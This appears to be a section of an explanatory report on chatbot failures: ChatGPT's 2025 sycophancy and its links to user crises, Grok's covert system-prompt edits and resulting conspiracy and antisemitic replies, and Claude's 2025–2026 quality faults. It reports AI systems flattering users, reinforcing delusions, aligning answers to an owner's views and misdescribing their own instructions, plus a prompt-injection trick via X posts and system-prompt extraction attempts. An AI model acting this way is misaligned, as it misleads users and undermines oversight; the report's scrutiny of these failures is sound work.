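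Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, called sycophancy "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests" and said that Microsoft's Copilot had the same problem. The best later experiment gives only limited support to his view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Some first discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

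People slightly disliked the extra sycophancy. On a five-point scale, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, although that difference was only weakly significant. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, so the researchers suggest that companies may have reached the level of sycophancy users like best. If so, A/B tests would move a model towards that level rather than make it ever more sycophantic.

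These were short conversations about economic choices, and people may want something different when they discuss a divorce or a novel they are writing. But the result suggests another reason for HH's success. HH differed from GG in many ways, and employees said that engineers had been trying to improve its science, coding and intuition. Testers may have liked those improvements and merely tolerated the flattery, and an A/B test of all the changes together could not separate the two reactions.

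### New rules for launches

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behavioural problems, including those with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible reasons to withhold a model. It would do so even if the only evidence of a problem was indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and the A/B test results were favourable. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and the company had used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to follow progress than to make decisions. Under the new rule, the testers' unease about HH could have been enough to stop its release.

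The company also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early. It had not announced the April update in detail because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to explain even small updates in future and list their known limitations. Willison, who had complained about the lack of such notes during the GPT-4 dispute in 2023, welcomed that promise.

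Outsiders have no good way to check whether OpenAI has kept the main promise. The postmortem does not specify how many testers must object or who decides when their judgment conflicts with the metrics, and the public may never see a version that testers block. Bad releases are easier to see than blocked ones, and a later quirk in ChatGPT's answers also came from a reward signal.

The commercial pressure that favoured HH also continued. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users protested that they had lost a friend. Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A memo attached to the announcement included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

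### Whether the fault was cured

The first informal checks after the rollback gave conflicting results. When CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether its reporter was a god, ChatGPT said there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. But about two weeks after the rollback, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little sign that OpenAI had fixed anything. Neither outlet could compare its results with a measured rate of sycophancy for HH, because OpenAI had not published one. If the restored version was still sycophantic but less so, as the Times reported, it could easily have produced both results.

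The most careful comparison of GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, is in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which also found a change in GPT-5 between August and October 2025. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had another model play a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half of the conversations used the ordinary ChatGPT website, with assistants copying the messages across by hand. In those conversations, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. Harmful behaviour included sycophancy, reinforcing delusions, escalating the emotional tone and giving bad advice. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

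The other half of the conversations used the API, where most researchers run their tests. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than on the website. A study that used only the API would therefore have exaggerated the difference between the two models for ordinary users. The samples were small, and the human graders agreed with each other only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

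Other companies' models are also sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 more models from eight companies. Each message leaned towards one choice, and every model gave more arguments for that choice than against it. The researchers found no significant change in this tendency since 2024. Sycophancy can also increase from one generation of a company's models to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 2.0 models an average sycophancy score of 1.43, the 2.5 generation 1.83 and the 3.0 generation 1.48. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was small but well beyond chance, and the 3.0 generation was statistically no better than 2.0.

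Studies of personal advice test whether chatbots side with users who have behaved badly, a failure that opening messages about investments would not reveal. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* describes a study that used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In 42% of cases, chatbots sided with people whose conduct the forum had judged inappropriate. Fortune (2026) reports a similar comparison that included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When asked about someone who had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park without bins, ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for looking for a bin. A forum's majority can be wrong or harsh, so the chatbots may have been right to disagree in some of these cases.

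Developers now publish some of their own measurements of sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's automated audits, which gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 1.77 and Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Each average came from about 4,000 test investigations. Anthropic's definition covers excessive, unrequested praise, agreement or apology. It would not necessarily cover a reply that leaves out the arguments against the user's plan, which is what Conlon and Schwardmann mainly counted.

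The effects on users are even harder to summarise than the behaviour. In the economic experiment, the ordinary chatbot gave far more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them, yet talking to it moved their choices away from those leanings on average. The researchers think its useful information outweighed its bias. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this benefit.

An average from a general sample is a poor guide to what happens to people in a crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such cases cannot show how common the problem is or whether the chatbot caused it. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people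 who would have been ill anyway, so it does not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, had sued in August. He began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. The April update, HH, was in general use for only a few days at the end of the month, so earlier versions must have produced most of his conversations, and withdrawing HH could not have fixed the behaviour in them. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a fault that tests using single messages would miss.

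## Grok's political replies and the prompt changes behind them, 2025

Three times in 2025, users caught Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, giving politically slanted or hateful replies. Each time, xAI blamed instructions added to the model's input, not the model itself. Outsiders could see some of these instructions but not others, so the three incidents are a test of how much users can learn from a system prompt that the company publishes or the chatbot repeats.

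User reports about Grok were also easier to check than complaints about ChatGPT's flattery, because many of the faulty answers were posts that anyone could open. On X, the social network Musk owns, anyone can tag the @grok account in a post and get a public reply.

### The line about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and Musk promoted the chatbot as "maximally truth-seeking". Within days, users were sharing screenshots in which it wrote that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company's quick fix was a new instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases.

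On the weekend of 22 February, users turned on Grok's "Think" setting and asked who the biggest spreader of misinformation was. The setting displays the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. There, Grok wrote that it had explicit instructions not to mention Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports that TechCrunch staff got the same result once, but that Grok was naming Trump again by Sunday morning.

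Other users tried to get the exact wording of Grok's instructions. Al-Sibai's *Get Grokked* describes one who demanded that Grok show its instructions along with its answer. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reproduced screenshots from a user called Wyatt Walls that showed the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A transcript on etn.se, which includes the time 3:41 AM Pacific on 23 February, contains the same line. In that transcript Grok was still drafting the answer "Elon Musk", so the instruction did not work reliably.

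Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real. In a post quoted by Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he wrote that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that this person was a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

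The confirmation showed that the instruction existed, but the rest depends on Babuschkin's word. His account also left it unclear whether the company had properly reviewed the change. The Decoder reports that reviewers missed it before a larger update went live, but if an employee made the change without anyone's confirmation, there may have been no real review. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review.

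Babuschkin argued that the episode showed the system was working, because xAI kept its prompts open. At the time, this meant only that the company did not stop users from extracting them. The prompt included an instruction never to display it, which he said was meant to keep it from appearing in ordinary answers.

Removing the line did not permanently restore the old answers. When The Decoder tested Grok 2 and Grok 3 in April, both replied that the largest source of misinformation was hard to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had altered the answers another way, such as through further training. That is plausible, but Grok also searches the web, and two months of news coverage could have changed what it found. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about controls other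 than the prompt.

### South Africa under a question about baseball

On 14 May 2025, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that white people, in this case farmers, are being killed in an organised racial campaign, to replies on other subjects. When a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of the Baltimore shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Other users got similar replies to a picture of a dog and to a post about cuts to Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. When users complained, Grok apologised and sometimes raised South Africa again in the next reply.

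The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, with documenting the behaviour first. CNBC and Gizmodo then confirmed the pattern independently.

Grok's replies were unusually strong evidence because readers could open them on Grok's own X account instead of trusting a screenshot. Someone could fake an AI Overview by editing a web page in a browser, but that would not put a post on Grok's account. The times on the replies also showed that they clustered within a few hours. The user's question appeared in the same thread, so a podcast that asked Grok for batting statistics could hardly have hidden an earlier request that explained the reply.

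Outsiders could in principle have steered Grok, because it searches X and can pick up instructions hidden in posts. In February, Fabian Stelzer had shown that posts about the invented phrase "FriedGangliaPartyTrap" made Grok answer any question containing it with a haiku, as Willison recounts in *14 posts tagged “grok”*. But the trick relied on a rare phrase in the user's question, and the questions about a shortstop, a dog and Medicaid did not contain one.

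Chance was also a poor explanation. A rare fault can produce many strange posts on a busy service, but they would be spread over the whole day, and two newsrooms would be unlikely to have both confirmed the pattern.

The posts still did not show how often Grok failed. The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Anyone checking later had to rely on screenshots and news reports.

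### The unauthorized modification

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted an explanation late on Thursday 15 May. It said that "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot, made at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had violated the company's "internal policies and core values", and whoever made it had circumvented the code review process.

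xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where visitors can see each change to a file. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to faults that automated systems missed.

The explanation fitted the evidence. Grok had often answered the question properly before changing the subject, as one would expect from an ordinary model with an extra instruction. Two computer scientists had told 404 Media that editing the system prompt was the obvious method for someone who wanted a fast change and did not care about side effects. Platformer described another method, which Anthropic had once used to make a version of Claude constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. It involved strengthening the part of the network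 that represented the bridge, which takes far more work than editing a prompt.

xAI did not name the person responsible. Many people suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and often shares claims about the persecution of white people there. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* adds a possible motive. The day before the change, Musk had shared a video of white crosses beside a South African road, in a post claiming that each one stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses commemorated murdered farmers of every race.

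Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof of Musk's involvement, and that employees might have wanted to tilt Grok in their boss's favour without being asked. The time of the change doesn't settle the question, because it was the middle of the night in California but 1:15 in the afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land on a trip with Trump. xAI is in a much better position to know, since it could date the edit to within minutes, presumably from a log, and such logs normally record which account made each edit.

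The modification may also have affected what Grok said about the Holocaust. On 15 May, it cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed, describing it as a number from "mainstream" sources that might have been manipulated. The Decoder suggested that the "white genocide" instruction had made Grok sceptical of established history in general, but noted on 19 May that xAI had not said whether the two were connected. The off-topic replies had already stopped when Grok questioned the figure, which fits poorly with that explanation. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* points out that the first prompts the company published described Grok as "extremely skeptical", so an instruction that xAI had approved could also have contributed.

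### Sixteen hours in July

In early summer, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July, he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

That evening, Grok's account posted that xAI knew about the posts, was working to remove them and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Late on Friday 11 July, the company issued a fuller statement apologising for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported.

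xAI traced the fault to an update of "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares a request before the model receives it. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, the update began adding a set of deprecated instructions, old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched off the bot on X at about 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update.

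The full statement, preserved on a personal website as *groks instructies*, lists 11 added instructions. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see whether a fault disappears, and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines together made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and repeat the hatred already present in a thread.

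Grok's instructions had changed several times by then, and outsiders could see only some of the changes:

| Date in 2025 | Change | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| By 23 February | Added: ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Removed after users found it | Users got Grok to repeat the line |
| 14 May, about 3:15 AM | Added: an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. Later removed | xAI described it; only Grok supplied a supposed text |
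| 6 or 7 July | Added: assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated | xAI's published prompts |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | Added: 11 deprecated instructions. Later deleted | xAI's statement, four days later |
| Late on 8 July | Removed from Grok 3: the "politically incorrect" line | xAI's published prompts |
| By 15 July | Added to Grok 4: answers must not follow the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok | xAI's published prompts |

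The dates of the published changes are slightly uncertain. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* dates the "politically incorrect" instruction to 6 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that Lucas Hansen of CivAI, an AI education group, dated the new lines to Monday 7 July.

### Checking the July account

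After the May incident, the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argued that a public prompt would make it impossible to add a political instruction secretly. The group, which forecasts AI development, acknowledged that a company could publish one prompt and use another, but expected the ordinary penalties for corporate lying to deter most companies.

In July, outsiders could not rely on xAI's published prompts to check what instructions Grok had received, though not necessarily because anyone lied. Simon Willison, the programmer who had compared ChatGPT's system prompts in April, searched the history of the published files and could not find the line about offending politically correct people. xAI updated those files by hand, and the bot on X had been receiving instructions that they did not contain. Willison recommended that the company automatically publish every new prompt when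 it goes into use. That would help only if the system recorded the final text sent to the model. A copy of the main prompt file could still omit anything that other software added afterwards.

The published files may have misled people. On 10 July, Willison's best guess was that the lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims had caused the antisemitic posts. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reports that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council had made a similar suggestion after noticing that xAI had removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Both were reasoning from the changes they could see. On 12 July, Willison added a note that xAI had blamed different lines.

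xAI's own first response was also to remove the "politically incorrect" line, so its staff may have suspected it too, or they may just have been cautious. The company later listed that line neither among the 11 added instructions nor among the causes. But it published none of the results of its ablations, so outsiders could not tell whether the line had played a smaller part.

Some evidence suggests that the published lines did affect Grok's politics. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok as its instructions changed. According to The Decoder's summary, by 11 July Grok's answers to more than half of them had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, though it still leaned left on social questions such as abortion. This shift is very different from praising Hitler, but it makes it harder to treat the deprecated code as the only change that mattered that week.

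The times of Grok's public posts offer another check. The new published lines were in place before the deprecated instructions took effect at 11 PM on 7 July. If Grok posted similar antisemitic replies between those two changes, the deprecated code could not explain them. ACS's *xAI's Grok bot goes on anti-Semitic tirade* says only that such posts began to appear after the 4 July update, which is too imprecise to show whether any fell in that interval, and xAI's deletions make the sequence harder to reconstruct.

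Publishing the prompts worked better for a smaller problem that emerged the same week. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In one case, it searched X for posts "from:elonmusk" that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. The interface displayed these searches, so users didn't have to rely on Grok's account of them.

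Grok 4's official prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Willison thought the model had probably inferred the connection from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. On 15 July, xAI confirmed much the same account, explaining that Grok, having no opinions of its own, had been searching for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with them. The company published the new prompt lines meant to stop this, so users could read them and test whether they worked.

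### The instructions or the model

xAI described the July fault as "independent of the underlying language model". Musk's own remarks are hard to square with that. On 9 July, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", in a post quoted by PolitiFact. Those are weaknesses of a model, since training largely determines how readily it goes along with a user. He also said that the foundation model, the trained model on which the bot runs, was itself at fault.

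Both accounts could be partly right, because the change that triggered the fault may not have been its only cause. xAI had good evidence that the lines added to the prompt were the trigger. It reported that the fault did not affect any other service using Grok's models, and that it did not recur in tests with the offending posts once engineers had deleted those lines. If new weights alone had been responsible, deleting the lines should not have fixed the fault. But the same lines might have done much less harm if given to another company's model.

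On 10 July, before xAI had published its explanation, the programmer Ian Bicking wrote that it was "very credulous" to blame the whole episode on a system prompt, because a small change of wording does not push other models into racism and Nazism. Even if the prompt had unlocked the behaviour, he wrote, that would show that xAI took a looser approach to safety than its competitors.

The GPT-4o episode gives his argument some support. ChatGPT's old instruction to match the user's "vibe" was similar to one of the three lines xAI blamed, yet OpenAI found that it had not caused even the flattery. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT answered people in private chats, while Grok replied in public threads that sometimes already contained extremist posts. A fairer test would give the 11 instructions and the same threads to several companies' models. xAI reported no such test, but others could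 attempt one using its list of the instructions.

Critics also disputed that users had manipulated Grok, saying that it had begun some of the antisemitic exchanges unprompted. If so, the instruction to reflect a post's tone cannot explain those cases, because the threads contained no hatred to reflect. The line about offending politically correct people might explain them, but it does not mention Jews, so Grok's remarks about surnames must also have drawn on its training or on other posts it had read on X.

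In the May incident, Grok answered a question about baseball with a lecture on South Africa, which the question clearly had not provoked. Many of the July replies, however, came during political arguments in which some users were probably trying to provoke Grok, so the public record showed less clearly whether Grok or the users had started it.

### Grok's account of its own instructions

During the May incident, Grok told users that it had been "instructed by my creators" to raise the subject, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which cites The Guardian. Grok later told a reporter that it had not been programmed to do so.

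The way a model gets information about itself can explain both answers. The system prompt is part of the text a model receives with each request, so the model can often copy it out accurately. It has no comparable access to its training, to the company's records or to what its prompt contained the day before. If Grok made its first statement while the extra instruction was in place and its second after xAI had removed it, both could have accurately described its prompt at the time. But Grok could also have produced either statement without drawing on any instruction, because a chatbot asked why it keeps mentioning South Africa will usually offer a plausible reason, such as an order from its makers.

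Grok also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a supposed text of the May instruction. The text directed Grok to accept "white genocide" as real and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". This would explain the behaviour almost perfectly, but a model can easily invent an instruction to match behaviour it has read about, and by then Grok's strange replies were widespread on X, which it can search. The AI Futures Project warned that the text might be a hallucination. It also noted a suggestion that another tool, not the system prompt, had inserted the command. xAI's statement confirmed that there had been an instruction on a political topic but did not give its wording.

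The February line had much better support. Walls's screenshots matched the transcript on etn.se word for word, which would be unlikely if each version had been invented independently, and Babuschkin then confirmed the instruction. But in the answers TechCrunch described, Grok inaccurately paraphrased the line as a ban on mentioning Musk or Trump. The actual line concerned sources that accused them of spreading misinformation. A model's exact quotation of its instructions is therefore more useful than its summary of them.

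In July, Grok gave several inconsistent explanations. It attributed its new frankness to recent changes at xAI. When a user asked about its missing posts, it blamed "higher-ups at xAI pulling strings". Around 6 PM Eastern time on 8 July, it described the posts as an error from "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's later finding that the model was not the cause.

An hour later, the same account posted the message about removing inappropriate content. PolitiFact attributed it to Grok, and Bloomberg Government attributed it to xAI. According to xAI's timeline, the company had already switched off the bot's replies at about 6:13 PM Eastern, so a person there probably wrote the message. xAI used the account for both the chatbot and its own announcements, so readers could not easily tell an official acknowledgement from another guess by the model.

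Posts about a model's fault can also affect how the model later describes itself. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about Grok's replies from the previous week and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". In response, xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

Users can also draw the wrong conclusion from a short answer. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, asked for its system prompt and got a message saying that it could not show it. Asked whether the prompt contained an instruction not to reveal it, Grok replied, "Yes." This suggested that xAI no longer deliberately left its prompts unprotected, as Babuschkin had said it did. Another user then showed that the website might be failing to display the prompt because of its formatting. Willison added that when a prompt did appear, Grok might have found the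 ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. No one outside xAI could tell which explanation was correct.

A model's statement about its instructions is therefore a lead that users can check. While the fault is still occurring, they can ask for the exact words in several new chats, without suggesting the answer. If the same wording keeps coming back, it is probably in the model's input. Users can then give the model that wording through the API and see whether it produces the behaviour. Only the company's records can show who wrote the wording and why.

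### The promises after May

The July incident was an early test of the safeguards xAI had promised in May, and they performed poorly. The deprecated instructions ran overnight before staff noticed a problem, and the bot stayed on until mid-afternoon. xAI said it normally tests changes to Grok's prompt against the range of people who use X before releasing them, but it did not explain why those tests had missed the problem.

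In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had actually introduced after May and whether its testing had revealed any warning signs before the updates of 14 May and 4 July. In its July statement, xAI mentioned new monitoring systems and release procedures but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether these differed from the ones it had already promised.

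xAI's record on publishing its prompts is easier to check. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest update it found was from December 2025. The evidence ran to 3 June 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks software projects, likewise put the last change about six months before the end of May 2026. There had been an earlier gap as well: in late October 2025, xAI's own GitHub page gave 2 September as the date of the last update.

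The prompt may not have changed in the six months since the file was last updated, but that would be surprising, because xAI edited Grok's instructions several times in one week of July 2025. The institute still described xAI as regularly releasing its prompts, and it gave OpenAI, Google and Meta no credit for prompt transparency. In April 2026, however, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

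xAI has since become SpaceXAI. In July 2026 it released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the tool's system prompt, according to Willison, but that prompt does not govern Grok's replies on X. The company launched a new flagship model the following month, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Whether it has published the instructions for Grok 4.6 remains unverified.

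Even an up-to-date prompt would answer only some of the questions that users raised in 2025. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue that a system prompt is evidence of what a developer wants, not of what the model will do. They recommend that companies record each version, the reason for the change and who approved it, along with tests of the model's behaviour under the new wording. Such a record would have shown who, if anyone, approved the February line, and could have shown which account made the 3:15 AM edit in May.

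## Claude's declining answers, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 and March 2026, users complained that Anthropic's model, Claude, was doing worse work than before. Anthropic eventually confirmed the complaints both times. The faults affected the quality of Claude's work rather than its values. Claude put Thai characters into English sentences, forgot why it had started a task and changed files it hadn't read.

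The complaints about Claude resembled those about GPT-4 in 2023, which nobody settled. The Claude complaints belong with the Gemini and Grok episodes because users noticed real faults that most of Anthropic's own tests did not detect.

### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims to give users the same quality on all of them. In August 2025, three faults in the serving layer caused it to miss that standard, as the company explained on 17 September in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

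The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, sent many more there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

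Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, if each is independent of the others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The requests were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky". Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so one user could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing.

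The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests also depended on where people had bought access to Claude. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault, which was easier to see, began on 25 August, when Anthropic put a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The software then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A person who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

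The third fault affected how the software chose each token, a word or part of a word, from the most probable candidates. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these candidates quickly on TPUs, and it was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results and drop the most probable token. For example, if the software dropped "Paris" after "The capital of France is", it had to choose among words to which the model had given a low probability.

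Anthropic had seen a related symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. It traced the symptom to a mismatch in precision. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so different steps could give different tokens the highest probability. On 26 August 2025, engineers released code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler error.

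This fault was especially hard to reproduce. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran just before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work perfectly once and fail the next time.

Anthropic first saw the compiler error in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. It then found that users' complaints about Opus 3 matched the error, and rolled back the code for that model on 12 September. It could not reproduce the error in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there too as a precaution.

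### Five weeks to an acknowledgement

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had grown more frequent and persistent.

Anthropic posted its first general acknowledgement, *Model output quality* (2025), on its status page on the evening of 8 September, California time. The post described two fixed faults, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests since 5 August. The company thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped it find the bugs, and denied ever degrading quality on purpose. Nine days later, the postmortem added the figures of 16% and 30%, which make the earlier wording look like an understatement.

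The notice did not include the corrupted output, but Willison (2025) recalled in *Anthropic status* that Anthropic had already reported a serving fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. This was probably the same fault, because the models and duration fit the corruption of 25 to 28 August.

In the 2025 blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late*, a programmer complained about the delay, reported "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions", and insisted that users hadn't been imagining the problems. The dates support that complaint, at least for users whose requests had gone to the wrong servers. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

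### What the evaluations missed

Anthropic's usual checks before releasing a change did not catch the decline. These checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a trial with a small group of users.

A benchmark could miss the misrouted requests. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, but 70% on a wrongly configured server (both percentages are invented). The expected score falls by 0.08 percentage points if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and by 1.6 points if 16% are. Chance can easily move the score on a test that size by about a point, so the fault would be very hard to detect in a single run.

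Claude also tends to recover from isolated mistakes, so a bad step during a task did not always make the final answer that the test scored wrong. A user watching the work would still have seen the mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Anthropic regularly evaluated its systems, but only afterwards promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems serving real users. This mattered because a test that bypasses the live routing software cannot detect when that software sends requests to the wrong place.

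The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random decline and did not point to any one cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected the rise to that day's load-balancing change, because the change seemed routine.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search further by limiting when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The company had the faulty answers on its own systems, but its engineers couldn't freely look through them for examples to reproduce. A slightly worse plan from the wrong server was also harder to recognize as a fault than a Thai word in an English answer. A user who got such a plan might just rephrase the question, and the engineers might never see that conversation.

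Anthropic asked users to send it examples of bad answers, using the `/bug` command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in the app. It did this rather than let engineers read every conversation, which would have shortened the search but reduced every user's privacy. It also promised better tools for investigating the examples and developed evaluations that could more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones.

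Willison, in *Anthropic*, welcomed the postmortem's detail but thought the company's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit". He also quoted the postmortem's denial: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, on 23 April 2026, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about three new faults. They were in Claude Code, which lets Claude read, edit and run code on a user's own computer, and in two related products. The faults lay in the software around the model, and Anthropic wrote that it had quickly confirmed that its API and the systems running the model were unaffected. The improvements it had promised in 2025 concerned those systems, and they may have worked.

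The first was a deliberate change to a setting called effort, which controls how much reasoning Claude writes before it acts. In February, Anthropic set the default to "high" for its new model, Opus 4.6. Some users complained that Claude reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to "medium", which in its tests had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the program explained the new setting.

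Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default. In this case Anthropic's tests had detected the loss, but the company had misjudged how much users would mind.

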